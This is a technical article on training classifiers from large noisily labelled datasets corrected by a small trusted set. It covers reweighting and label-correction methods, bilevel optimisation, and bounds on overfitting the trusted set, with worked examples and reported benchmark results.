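# When a small trusted label set is too small, mislabelled or poisoned

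## How a small trusted set corrects a large weakly labelled one

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labelled examples, such as photographs marked with the object they show or questions paired with answers. Careful labelling is expensive, so many methods combine two datasets. The *weak pool* is a large training set of n examples with unreliable labels, which may come from web text, untrained annotators or another model. The *trusted set* is a much smaller set of m examples whose labels the method assumes are correct. The model learns mostly from the weak pool, and the method uses the trusted set to decide which pool labels to keep, discount or rewrite. A *gold label* is any label that a method treats as true, even if it is wrong.

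Clothing1M, a common test dataset for these methods, holds a million photographs of clothes from shop websites in 14 categories, including T-shirts, shirts and knitwear. Its labels come from the text that sellers wrote around the pictures, so a cardigan described as "perfect over a shirt" may be labelled a shirt. Human annotators have also labelled 50,000 of the images, which can supply a trusted set. *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2019) used 7,000 clean images to raise test accuracy from 68.9% with ordinary training to 73.7%.

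Neither set is enough alone, because neural networks can memorize wrong labels along with right ones, and a small clean set gives them too little to learn from. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018), Ren, Zeng and colleagues measured both problems on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after flipping 40% of the training labels to random classes. A network trained on the corrupted pool reached 68.0% accuracy on test images, and one trained on only 1,000 clean images reached 46.6%. Enlarging the clean set would help, but human labels cost far more than machine-generated ones. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection on TikTok, $29 bought 25,000 labels from a language model, while $44 bought 530 from people.

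### Kinds of label error

How well a correction works depends on how the labelling errors are distributed. *Uniform noise* spreads them at random over all classes, so a mislabelled truck is as likely to be labelled "frog" as "automobile". It is easy to generate and is the main baseline in experiments, although Cordeiro and Carneiro (2020), in *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, consider it unlikely to resemble real data.

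*Structured noise* follows a pattern. For example, trucks are mislabelled as automobiles and deer as horses. Experimenters imitate this with flip noise, which relabels a share of each class as one or two other classes, or with hierarchical noise, which mixes only related classes, so "bed" may become "couch" but never "beaver". Ren and colleagues also tested a background flip, in which examples of any class can be relabelled as a single background class, as happens when annotators overlook an object.

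All of these patterns depend on the class alone. Real errors also depend on the individual input, since a blurred photograph gets more wrong labels than a sharp one of the same object. The general model of label noise is p(ỹ | x, y), the probability of the noisy label ỹ given the input x and the true label y. Class-based noise is the special case in which this probability does not depend on x. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) ran statistical tests on human labels for the CIFAR photographs and confirmed that human errors vary with the features of the image. It also found a large gap between how correction methods perform on human noise and on synthetic noise, so the many results that rest on synthetic noise alone should be treated with caution. Machine annotators have their own error patterns, and one of the two language models in the TikTok study flagged too much in topics rich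 in metaphor.

Web searches add open-set noise, meaning pictures that belong to none of the listed classes. Relabelling cannot fix such a picture because no listed class is correct, so the only remedy is to give it little or no weight.

Random errors push the labels in no consistent direction (*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, 2026), so a large pool partly averages them out. But structured errors all push the same way, so a larger pool only repeats them.

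### Weights, rewritten labels and error rates

*Reweighting* gives each pool example a weight that sets how much it counts in training. Earlier schemes computed the weight from the example's loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the label. But high-loss examples should count less when the problem is wrong labels, and more when the problem is a rare class, because the model has seen too few examples of that class. Ren and colleagues argued that the problem is not properly defined without an unbiased set to measure against. They therefore defined the best weights as those that give the lowest loss on a small clean set, and recomputed them at every training step.

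On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise and 1,000 clean images, the method's learned example weights gave 86.9% accuracy and purely random weights gave 86.1%, so the trusted labels contributed little. The gap was much larger under structured noise. With 40% of labels flipped to a background class and ten clean images per class, random weights gave 69.5% and learned weights 86.7%. A simpler method still came close, reaching 85.2% by training on the noisy pool, stopping early and then training a little more on the same clean images.

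Shu and colleagues replaced the separate weights with one small network, Meta-Weight-Net, which has a single hidden layer of 100 units. It takes an example's current loss and returns a weight between zero and one. They use the trusted set to train it. Under uniform noise, the learned weight falls as the loss grows. On Clothing1M, it first rises and then falls, which favours moderately hard photographs over easy ones and probable errors. The design is stable and compact, but it gives two examples with the same loss the same weight, even if one is a difficult photograph with the right label and the other is an easy one with a wrong label.

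Selection is the special case in which a weight of zero removes an example. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used selection to train strong language models on the answers of weaker ones. They trained a small network on labelled questions to predict whether the weak model's answer was correct from that model's internal activations, and kept only the highest-scoring answers. In one set of general-knowledge tests, the weak model answered 43.1% of questions correctly. A larger model trained on its filtered answers reached 80.9%, compared with 74.7% when trained on randomly chosen answers and 81.2% when trained on true labels.

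A second family of methods rewrites the label. In *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning*, Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais (2019) trained a correction network that takes a pool example's features and noisy label and returns a new label, expressed as probabilities over all classes. They illustrate this with a photograph of a dog labelled "automobile". Reweighting can at best discard this harmful example, but the correction network made it useful by giving "dog" the highest probability.

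Gold Loss Correction estimates how often each class receives each wrong label. Its designers, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, collect these rates in a matrix C, where Cᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of true class i carries the label j. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on the weak pool, errors included, so that it predicts the noisy label.
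2. Run it on the trusted examples of class i and average its predicted probabilities. The average is row i of the estimated matrix.
3. Train a new classifier. For pool examples, pass its output through the matrix before comparing it with the noisy label. For trusted examples, compare directly.

Suppose that 40% of trucks are labelled "automobile". If a new classifier predicts "truck" with full confidence, the matrix converts that prediction to 60% "truck" and 40% "automobile". This matches the labels on trucks in the pool, so the correct prediction fits the noisy labels best. The estimate of the matrix assumes that, once the input is known, the noisy label does not depend on the true one. This holds whenever the input determines the true class. In a test on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the estimated matrix with the true one and gained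 less than one percentage point, so the estimate was already close. However, the matrix is the same for every image of a class, so it cannot represent the blurred photograph's higher risk of being mislabelled.

Shu and colleagues compared the designs on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 clean images. They used a different network for each type of noise, so the figures can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Accuracy, 40% uniform noise | Accuracy, 40% flip noise |
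|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% | 43.0% |
| Separate example weights | 60.8% | 51.0% |
| Meta-Weight-Net | 67.7% | 58.6% |
| Gold Loss Correction | 61.3% | 62.2% |

Gold Loss Correction performs best under flip noise, which a table of class-to-class error rates describes exactly. Meta-Weight-Net performs best under uniform noise, where a high loss is a good sign that a label is wrong.

### The two-level problem

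Reweighting and label rewriting share one mathematical form. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on pool example i, Lⱼ(θ) for the loss on trusted example j, and wᵢ for the weight of pool example i. The problem is then:

Inner level: θ̂(w) = the θ that minimizes Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Outer level: choose w ≥ 0 to minimize (1/m) Σⱼ Lⱼ(θ̂(w))

The *inner level* trains the model on the weighted pool. The *outer level* sets the weights to minimize the *meta-objective*, the average loss on the trusted set. In Meta-Weight-Net, the outer level adjusts the parameters of the weighting network, and in Meta Label Correction it adjusts those of the correction network. Gold Loss Correction has no outer level because it estimates its matrix once and then trains the model.

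The same problem now appears in fine-tuning large language models. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) weights each question-and-answer pair in a large collection by its effect on a small, high-quality set. The weights must sum to one, which rules out the useless solution of setting them all to zero.

An exact solution would require training the model to the end for every candidate set of weights. Ren and colleagues look only one training step ahead. Each iteration draws a small batch from the pool and proceeds as follows:

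1. Take a trial step with the weights left as unknowns: θ⁺(w) = θ − α Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ). Here α is the step size, and the gradient ∇ℓᵢ is the direction in which the loss on example i rises fastest.
2. Evaluate the meta-objective at θ⁺(w) and compute the *meta-gradient*, the direction in which the weights must move to lower it. Move the weights that way.
3. Return to θ and take the real step with the new weights.

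In their version, every weight starts at zero in each batch. After the update, the method sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) analyses a variant that carries the weights over from step to step and keeps them between zero and one. The look-ahead takes a lot of computation in either form. *Faster Meta Update Strategy for Noise-Robust Deep Learning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports that such methods take three to seven times as long to train as usual, and that the meta-gradient accounts for more than 80% of the computation in Meta-Weight-Net.

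### Why agreement with the trusted gradient raises a weight

The second step has a simple form. Write gᵢ for ∇ℓᵢ(θ), the gradient of pool example i, and ḡ for the average gradient of the trusted examples at the trial point, (1/m) Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ⁺). The trial step depends on wᵢ only through the term −α wᵢ gᵢ, so a small increase in wᵢ shifts θ⁺ in the direction −α gᵢ. By the chain rule, the derivative of the meta-objective with respect to wᵢ is

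∂/∂wᵢ [(1/m) Σⱼ Lⱼ(θ⁺(w))] = −α (ḡ · gᵢ)

To lower the meta-objective, the weight must move against this derivative. With an outer step size η,

change in wᵢ = η α (ḡ · gᵢ)

The dot product ḡ · gᵢ is positive when the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees. A training step on example i then also lowers the loss on the trusted set, so the example gains weight. When the dot product is negative, the step would raise the trusted loss, so the example loses weight. The size of the change also depends on the length of the gradients. An example that the model already fits has a gradient near zero, so its weight hardly changes.

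In a layered network the dot product splits further. Ren and colleagues show that each layer contributes the similarity of the two examples' inputs to that layer, multiplied by the similarity of their error signals. For the squared loss, Zhang and colleagues derive an approximate version for very wide networks:

change in wᵢ ∝ uᵢ Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) uⱼ

Here each u is a residual, the model's output minus the label, and K(xᵢ, xⱼ) measures how similarly the network treats pool input xᵢ and trusted input xⱼ. Each trusted example therefore mainly affects the weights of pool examples that resemble it. If a kind of garment is missing from the trusted set, its pool examples get their weights from other trusted examples that look similar.

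### A case small enough to work by hand

In a simple example, the one-parameter model f = θx starts at θ = 0 and has squared loss ½(f − y)². Every input is x = 1, and the true label is +1. The gradient of the loss is (θx − y)x, which here equals −y. Each weight also starts at zero, so the trial point is θ itself and the formula is exact.

One trusted example, correctly labelled +1, has a gradient of −1. A pool example correctly labelled +1 also has a gradient of −1, so the product of the two gradients is +1 and the pool example's weight rises by ηα. A pool example wrongly labelled −1 has a gradient of +1, so the product is −1 and its weight falls by ηα.

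With three trusted examples, the average decides.

| Trusted labels | Average trusted gradient ḡ | Change for pool label +1 | Change for pool label −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | −1 | +ηα | −ηα |
| +1, +1, −1 | −1/3 | +ηα/3 | −ηα/3 |
| +1, −1, −1 | +1/3 | −ηα/3 | +ηα/3 |

If one of the three trusted labels is wrong, the signal falls to a third of its size. Two wrong labels reverse it, so mislabelled pool examples gain weight and correct ones lose it. The *trusted error rate* ε is the fraction of trusted labels that are wrong. In this example, the signal is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so it vanishes when half the labels are wrong.

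The damage in the middle row depends on the algorithm. Ren and colleagues rescale the weights to sum to one, which cancels a factor of one third, so the correct examples still receive all the weight. A method that adds small changes to stored weights needs three times as many steps. The damage is greater with real data, because examples differ in many other ways that also enter the dot product, and a weaker signal is harder to distinguish from those differences. In the bottom row, rescaling still gives all the weight to the wrong labels.

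Some real inputs also resemble each other more than others do, so the relevant error rate for a pool example is the one among similar trusted examples. A trusted set of clothing photographs may be 99% correct overall, but if most of its few pictures of knitted dresses are labelled "knitwear", the correction can still favour that wrong label for knitted dresses throughout the pool.

### What the word "trusted" assumes

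The word "trusted" covers at least three separate assumptions. Ren and colleagues ask for a validation set that is clean, unbiased and consistent with how users will evaluate the model. Seven years later, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the effect of that set's quality and bias was still not fully understood.

One assumption is that the trusted set holds enough examples. The outer level can adjust n weights to reduce the loss on only m trusted examples, and when m is small it can fit their accidental features. The meta-objective then falls while accuracy on new data stalls or drops, which is called overfitting the trusted set. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen and Ta, 2026) reports this pattern in a variant of Meta Label Correction that needs less compute. The trusted loss converged well, but test accuracy fell significantly below that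 of the original method. Gold Loss Correction is vulnerable for a different reason. Each row of its matrix is an average over the trusted examples of one class, so a class with only two examples gives an unreliable row.

These methods also assume that the gold labels are correct. When they are wrong, the signal weakens and can even reverse, as in the three-example case. In Gold Loss Correction, a truck with the trusted label "automobile" adds its predictions to the wrong row and distorts the estimated rates. The kind of error matters here too. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) describes a method that replaces clean labels with a noisy validation set drawn from the same distribution as the pool. It reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 80% uniform noise. With ten classes and random errors, the right label is still the most common one for each kind of image, so the average can keep its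 direction. Structured errors can make a single wrong label the most common one, in which case the average may not keep its direction.

The last assumption is that nobody has tampered with the trusted set. *Poisoning* is tampering with data so that the trained model or the correction behaves as an attacker wants. An attacker who changes one trusted label alters ḡ, and through it the weight of every pool example that resembles the relabelled one, whereas changing one pool label alters only one gradient among n.

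## Overfitting the trusted set, and regularizing the meta-objective

A reweighting method may have thousands of weights to set and only a few hundred trusted labels to set them by. The look-ahead step shows how much freedom this leaves. If the weights change by small amounts δ₁ to δₙ, the loss on trusted example j changes by about

−α Σᵢ δᵢ (gᵢ · ∇Lⱼ)

Choosing a target for each of the m trusted losses gives m linear equations in n unknowns. When n is much larger than m and the model has many parameters, this system usually has a solution, so the outer level can lower the loss on each trusted example separately. Doing so may or may not help on other images. Suppose one trusted photograph shows a T-shirt on a striped carpet. Favouring pool images with correct T-shirt labels lowers the loss on that photograph and also helps with other T-shirts. Favouring any striped image labelled "T-shirt"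 also lowers that loss, but it helps only with that photograph.

The *gap* is the model's expected loss on new examples minus its average loss on the trusted set, and it measures the damage from overfitting. The results below assume that the trusted and new examples come from the same distribution, but the pool may come from a different one.

### Choosing the best of T weightings

The gap is easiest to calculate for plain selection. Fix T weightings of the pool before looking at the trusted labels, train a model on each, and keep the model with the lowest trusted loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, prove that

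expected gap ≤ √(log T / 2m)

where log is the natural logarithm. A single model chosen in advance has an expected gap of zero, because the trusted examples are new to it. But its trusted loss still fluctuates around the true value by an amount of order 1/√m, and picking the lowest of T losses favours models that were lucky. The proof limits this luck with Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities. If X is the gap of one fixed model, the lemma gives E[exp(sX)] ≤ exp(s²/8m) for any s > 0. It follows that the largest of T gaps is on average at most log T/s + s/8m. Setting s = √(8m log T) makes this as small as possible and gives the bound.

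| Weightings compared (T) | m = 50 | m = 200 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

These are upper limits, but the real effect can come close to them. If 1,000 models each misclassified 30% of new photographs, with independent errors, the model with the fewest mistakes on 50 trusted photographs would appear to have an error rate of about 11%, a gap of 0.19. On 1,000 trusted photographs, the lowest apparent error rate would be about 25%. Bao and colleagues tested how the gap depends on m with a random search over 1,000 weightings, using ten trusted-set sizes between 10 and 1,000. The measured gap was roughly proportional to 1/√m.

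The same formula applies to free weights. If the method can keep or drop each pool example, there are 2ⁿ possible weightings, and the bound becomes √(0.35 n/m). The bound exceeds 1, and so rules out nothing, once the pool is about three times as large as the trusted set. With 2,000 pool examples and 200 trusted ones, the bound is 1.9. The true gap could still be small, because many subsets of the pool produce nearly the same model, but counting weightings cannot guarantee that.

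Nobody can train 2²⁰⁰⁰ models, so in practice people try a few thousand random weightings and keep the one with the lowest trusted loss. This keeps the gap small, but the weightings it finds are poor. Bao and colleagues show that the best of T random weightings has a trusted loss within L√n / T^(1/n) of the lowest possible, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. Halving this margin takes 2ⁿ times as many trials.

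### A bound for gradient-based weighting

Gradient descent can find much better weightings, because it uses the trusted labels to build each new weighting from the last. Bao and colleagues analyse a version called unrolled differentiation. It trains the model for K steps on the weighted pool, computes the meta-gradient by differentiating through all K steps, and updates the weighting. Then it resets the model to its starting parameters and repeats, for T updates in total.

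Every weighting after the first depends on the trusted labels, so counting weightings no longer works. The analysis instead measures how much the outcome depends on any single trusted example. A method is *β-uniformly stable on validation* (the validation set is the trusted set) if, for every pool and every trusted set of size m, replacing one trusted example changes the expected loss on any new example by at most β. The expectation is over the method's random choices, such as the order in which it draws examples.

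A swapping argument shows how stability limits the gap. Let z₁ be a trusted example and z a new example from the same distribution. Correcting with z₁ in the trusted set and testing on z gives, on average, the same loss as correcting with z in its place and testing on z₁. The expected gap is therefore the average amount by which the loss on z₁ falls when z₁ replaces z in the trusted set. Stability limits that amount to β.

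For unrolled differentiation, β is of order

T^κ / m as the number of outer steps grows, and (1 + αγ)^(2K) / m as the number of inner steps grows.

The factor 1/m comes from random sampling. Each outer step draws one trusted example, so two runs whose trusted sets differ in one example stay identical until that example is drawn, which has probability 1/m at each step.

After that the runs drift apart, and more outer steps give them more time to diverge. The exponent κ lies between 0 and 1, so the bound grows more slowly than T. κ is closer to 1 when the trusted loss curves more sharply as a function of the weights. Longer inner training allows sharper curvature, which can bring κ close to 1 and make the bound almost proportional to T.

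Each inner step can stretch the distance between two models by a factor of up to 1 + αγ, where α is the inner step size and γ limits how quickly the gradient of a pool example's loss changes with the model's parameters. K steps can therefore stretch it by up to (1 + αγ)^K, and the bound contains the square of this factor. If αγ is 0.01, the squared factor is 3.6 after 64 inner steps and about 27,000 after 512. Bao and colleagues also construct a tiny network whose sensitivity to the weights does grow exponentially with K, so the exponential is not due only to a loose proof.

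The bound grows much more slowly for simpler models. If the inner loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, the bound grows only as K². If the loss is strongly convex, with at least a fixed amount of upward curvature everywhere, the bound doesn't depend on K. A linear classifier trained with weight decay on fixed image features has a strongly convex loss, so training it to convergence doesn't loosen the bound.

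None of this gives a usable number for a real network, because κ and γ are unknown. The proof also assumes that the outer step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t at step t, which Bao and colleagues acknowledge differs from practice.

The selection bound grows only as √(log T) with more trials and does not depend on the length of inner training, while the bound for gradient-based weighting can grow sharply with both. But doubling the trusted set halves the bound for gradient-based weighting and cuts the selection bound by only 29%. Comparing upper bounds cannot settle which method overfits more, but the way they use the trusted labels suggests that gradient-based weighting does. It uses them at every outer step to move the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on those same examples, whereas selection uses them once, to rank finished models.

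### Overfitting on handwritten digits

Bao and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They drew 2,000 training images, 200 trusted images and 1,000 test images, and gave each training image a random wrong label with probability one half. Each training image had its own weight, and the model was a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. They averaged the results over five runs.

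With many inner and outer steps, the trusted loss kept falling while the test loss rose. With very few steps, the method underfitted because the weights had not moved far enough. Reducing the inner step size from 0.3 to 0.1 delayed overfitting until 1,024 inner steps. This fits the bound, in which a smaller step size offsets a larger number of steps. The curves show losses, not accuracies. Test loss can rise because a model assigns higher probability to its existing mistakes, so the experiment does not show how many more digits the overfitted model misclassified.

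Random search on the same data did not overfit, even with many trials and long inner training. But its trusted loss was clearly higher than that of gradient-based weighting, and its test loss was also relatively poor. A method that overfits the trusted set somewhat can therefore still give a better model than one with a smaller gap between trusted and test loss.

Random search can do better than the gradient method when there are few outer parameters. Bao and colleagues also built an artificial regression problem with ten training examples, two trusted examples and only four outer parameters. Random search could cover a space this small, and both methods fitted the two trusted examples well. The gradient method overfitted much more and had the higher test loss.

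### Later bounds

Most practical methods do not reset the model after each change of weights. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (Ding, Lei and colleagues, 2022) extended the analysis to methods where both the weights and the model continue from their last values. For neural networks with one inner step per outer step, the bound is again of order T^κ/m. With many inner steps, it becomes nearly proportional to T. These results also assume shrinking step sizes. Carrying the model over can cause overfitting in another way, because the model still reflects earlier weightings.

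Ding and colleagues also improved the guarantee for a single trusted set. A bound on the expected gap averages over all possible trusted sets, but a user has only one. The earlier high-probability bound contained a term of order β√m, which the new one replaces with β log m. For β = 0.01 and m = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, this lowers the term from 0.32 to 0.07. Both bounds also contain a separate term of order 1/√m, so the improvement matters mainly when long training has made β large.

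In the same paper, Ding and colleagues object that the 2021 proof treats the trained model as independent of the weights, even though changing the weights changes the model. The objection does not seem to apply to the published argument, because Bao and colleagues calculate how far the trained model moves when the weights change and include that movement in their constants. Their result is still limited to methods that reset the model.

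Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, replaced the worst case with an average. They measure how far the final weights and model parameters move, on average, when one trusted example changes. If β is the root-mean-square movement, R the expected trusted loss and ℓ a limit on the curvature of the trusted loss, then

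expected gap ≤ √(2ℓR) β + ℓβ²/2

A low trusted loss now tightens the bound. With ℓ = 1 and β = 0.01, lowering R from 0.5 to 0.005 reduces the bound from 0.010 to 0.001. But an overfitted run also has a low trusted loss, so the improvement is real only if β stays small. For neural networks, their limit on β contains a factor that grows as 2^(T/2), where T is the number of outer steps, so the limit is too large to be informative after even a hundred steps. *Meta Additive Model*, another 2026 paper, uses the earlier worst-case definition to bound the gap of an automatic weighting scheme for interpretable models.

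Zhang, Chen and colleagues also repeated the digit experiment with 2,000 trusted images, as many as in the pool. With 32 inner steps, overfitting still occurred, and the test error began to rise after about 3,000 outer steps.

Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, split the expected squared error of the meta-gradient into bias and variance. The bias comes from approximations, such as stopping the inner training early. The variance comes from which examples happen to be in the pool and the trusted set. For strongly convex inner problems, their bound on the variance is the sum of two terms, one proportional to 1/n and the other to 1/m, where n is the size of the pool and m is the size of the trusted set. Neither term depends on the number of steps, so more computation can reduce the bias but not the variance.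 When the pool is large and the trusted set is small, the 1/m term will usually be larger. Every outer step uses the same trusted set, so its errors tend to repeat and accumulate in the weights.

### Penalties on the weights and on the model

A penalty on the weights limits how far they can move to fit the trusted set. Bao and colleagues write each weight as wᵢ = σ(λᵢ), where λᵢ can be any number and the sigmoid function σ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)) turns it into a value between zero and one. They add a penalty at each level:

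Outer level: minimize (1/m) Σⱼ Lⱼ + (μ/2) Σᵢ λᵢ²

Inner level: minimize the weighted pool loss + (ν/2) ‖θ‖²

The coefficient μ sets the strength of the penalty on the weight parameters, and ν sets the strength of ordinary weight decay, which pulls the model's own parameters towards zero. Both make the method more stable. At each outer step, the μ penalty shrinks the differences between two runs' weights, which lowers the exponent κ. At each inner step, the ν penalty pulls the two runs' models together, which reduces the stretching factor from 1 + αγ to 1 + α(γ − ν).

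The outer penalty is smallest when every λᵢ is zero. Since σ(0) = ½, it has the side effect of pulling every weight towards one half. If all the weights equal one half, the weighted pool loss is half the ordinary loss. Without weight decay, it has the same minimum, and gradient descent follows the same path as uncorrected training with half the step size. A strong penalty thus restores uncorrected training, in which a wrong label counts as much as a right one.

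It is possible to calculate how strong is too strong. At a minimum of the outer objective, the pull of the penalty balances the pull of the trusted loss:

μλᵢ = −wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) × (derivative of the trusted loss with respect to wᵢ)

The product wᵢ(1 − wᵢ) is at most ¼, so |λᵢ| ≤ G/4μ, where G is the largest magnitude the derivative can take. When μ equals G, all the weights lie between 0.44 and 0.56, and the correction does almost nothing. When μ is a tenth of G, they can range from 0.08 to 0.92. A single pool example among thousands usually has little influence on the trusted loss, so G is small and μ must be small too.

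The size of the pool leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a method gives weight 0.9 to the correct labels and 0.1 to the wrong ones in a pool of 2,000 examples. Every λᵢ is then 2.2 or −2.2, and the penalty is about 4,800μ. With ten classes, a model that guesses at random has a trusted loss of about 2.3. At μ = 0.001 the penalty is 4.8, so separating the labels adds more to the objective than it could remove by reducing the trusted loss from 2.3 to zero. The trusted loss is an average over examples while the penalty is a sum over weights, so a value of μ that works for one pool will be too strong for a much larger one.

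The penalty can also pull the weights towards starting values λᵢ⁰ other than zero, by replacing λᵢ² with (λᵢ − λᵢ⁰)². These values could come from a low-compute method that downweights high-loss examples. A strong penalty would then restore that method instead of uncorrected training. This helps only if the method is better than no correction, which it may not be for a pool with rare classes.

Bao and colleagues tested both penalties on the digits and on a second task with images of handwritten characters. In the second task, the outer level learned about 200,000 parameters of a feature extractor from 100 trusted images. Either penalty alone usually reduced overfitting, and a larger coefficient worked better within a range. Too much weight decay could make the optimization unstable. Neither penalty was clearly better across the two tasks.

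Using both penalties was usually slightly worse than using the better one alone. Bao and colleagues hypothesize that once one penalty has dealt with the overfitting, the other only raises the trusted loss. This is plausible, but they leave a deeper analysis to future work. It makes sense to tune one penalty before adding another.

Bao and colleagues tuned the penalty coefficients and learning rates on a second labelled set as large as the trusted set. On the digits, the regularized method therefore used 400 clean labels, although only 200 of them entered the meta-objective. A user with 400 clean labels could instead put them all into the trusted set, which would halve the 1/m bound without adding a penalty term. The experiment does not compare these two uses.

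### Fewer steps and simpler weighting functions

Early stopping takes the least computation of any regularizer, since it reduces the number of steps. Fewer outer steps give the weights less time to fit chance features of the trusted set, and fewer inner steps make the model less sensitive to the weights. But the trusted loss cannot be used to decide when to stop, because it keeps falling after the test loss starts to rise. The right number of steps also depends on how fast the weights change relative to the model, so a number that works for one pair of learning rates may not work for another.

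The best number of steps also varies widely across datasets. Zhou and colleagues trained linear classifiers with a separate penalty for each model parameter and learned the penalties from a validation set. On a heart-disease dataset with 100 training examples, raising the number of inner steps from 64 to 256 lowered test accuracy from 82.0% to 71.2%. On the a1a dataset, with 1,605 training examples, the same change raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 83.3%. These experiments learned penalties rather than example weights, but a fixed rule for the number of steps is unlikely to be safer in a harder problem.

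Meta-Weight-Net replaces the free weights with a small network, which has about 300 parameters regardless of the pool's size. These parameters can still outnumber the trusted labels, but they define only a single curve from loss to weight, so a striped T-shirt and a plain one with the same loss get the same weight.

The selection bound shows how much such a restriction can help. The table below applies the bound to a pool of 2,000 examples in ten classes and a trusted set of 200. The losses and clusters must come from a model trained on the pool alone, so that the list of possible weightings does not depend on the trusted labels.

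| Rule for choosing which pool examples to keep | Possible weightings | Bound on the expected gap |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for the whole pool | 2,001 | 0.14 |
| One of 20 loss thresholds for each class | 20¹⁰ | 0.27 |
| Keep or drop each of 100 clusters of similar images | 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.42 |
| Keep or drop each example | 2²⁰⁰⁰ | 1.86 (no limit) |

This calculation does not cover Meta-Weight-Net itself, because its losses change during training and come to depend on the trusted labels. The table still shows the trade-off. A single threshold is hard to overfit but uses only the loss. A separate threshold for each class can account for some classes being harder or noisier than others, but the bound is about twice as large.

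Small weighting networks are popular, but there is little direct evidence that they overfit less than separate example weights. Meta-Weight-Net beat separate example weights in the CIFAR-100 comparison by Shu and colleagues, but those weights were reset to zero in every batch, so they could not gradually fit the trusted set over thousands of steps as stored weights can. The difference may have other causes, such as the smoother weights that a shared function produces. A clean test would compare stored example weights with a weighting network on the same trusted set and plot the gap for both.

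### Tuning a penalty without more trusted labels

The simplest way to choose a penalty coefficient is to hold out part of the trusted set. The trusted loss on the full set can't be used for this, because it is usually lowest with no penalty. With 200 trusted labels, a user could run the correction on 160 and choose among ten coefficients using the other 40. By the selection bound, the chosen coefficient's loss on those 40 labels underestimates its expected loss by at most 0.17 on average. This is a rough basis for a choice, and it leaves the correction with a fifth fewer labels.

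Cross-validation makes better use of the same labels:

1. Divide the trusted set into five equal parts.
2. For each coefficient, run the correction five times. Leave out a different part each time and measure the loss on that part.
3. Choose the coefficient with the lowest average loss on the parts left out.
4. Run the correction once more with that coefficient on all the trusted labels.

Every trusted label now helps to set weights and to choose the coefficient, but never in the same run. If the five parts behaved like one independent set of 200, the limit for ten coefficients would fall from 0.17 to 0.08. The true figure is less certain, because the five runs share most of their data. The procedure can also choose the number of outer steps, since each run can record its held-out loss as it goes. The held-out loss of the chosen settings is still slightly optimistic, so it should not serve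 as the final estimate of performance.

Testing ten coefficients with five-part cross-validation requires 50 runs of a method that already takes several times as long as ordinary training. Trying only three or four widely spaced coefficients reduces the computation and the risk of choosing one by luck. Bao and colleagues did not test cross-validation within the trusted set, so its benefit for these penalties has yet to be measured.

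Labels from the weak pool can sometimes replace the held-out trusted labels. If half of the pool labels are wrong at random in a ten-class problem, a model with accuracy a on the true labels agrees with a fraction 0.06 + 0.44a of the noisy ones. A better model agrees more often, so noisy labels held out from training can rank the coefficients. For a model with 90% accuracy, 2,000 such labels measure accuracy about as precisely as 140 trusted ones.

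This calculation depends on uniform noise. If annotators often label trucks as automobiles, a model that copies this mistake matches the pool labels more often than one that does not. Choosing the coefficient by held-out pool labels would then select the one that corrects least, which for the sigmoid penalty is the strongest. These labels are therefore a reasonable guide only when a user has good reason to believe the errors are random.

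Zhou and colleagues reduce the need for a penalty by averaging. Their method divides the available data into pool and trusted parts in several ways, computes a meta-gradient for each split, and updates the weights with the average. In their bound, averaging over U splits divides the variance by U, but the proof treats the splits as independent. The splits reuse the same examples, so the variance will fall by less than a factor of U, and no number of splits can remove the part due to the small dataset.

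They tested the method on small greyscale images with 8,000 training examples, half of them mislabelled, and 2,000 validation examples. A version that used five splits and updated the weights during training reached 91.2% test accuracy with a one-hidden-layer network. An older gradient method with a single split reached 85.9%, and uncorrected training reached 74.2%. The first two methods differ in more than the number of splits, so adding the averaging to two other recent methods is a cleaner comparison. That raised their accuracy by 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

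In tests of learned penalties on two small datasets, adding splits lowered the test loss up to 20 splits on one and 80 on the other, then raised it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the increase to growing bias in the meta-gradient, and recommend five or ten splits.

How they make the splits for mislabelled data also matters. Pool examples have no trusted labels, so the method moves those that the model itself classifies as clean into the trusted part. This enlarges the trusted set without any new labelling, which may account for some of the improvement. With random errors, the model's classifications are probably good enough. With structured errors, a model that has learned to label trucks as automobiles will classify those labels as clean, and the method will add those examples to the trusted set.

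## How the correction degrades during training

Reweighting often works well early in training and worse later. One cause is overfitting the trusted set. The signal from the trusted labels can also fade, the weights can concentrate on a few examples, and the model can memorize the trusted set indirectly through the changing weights.

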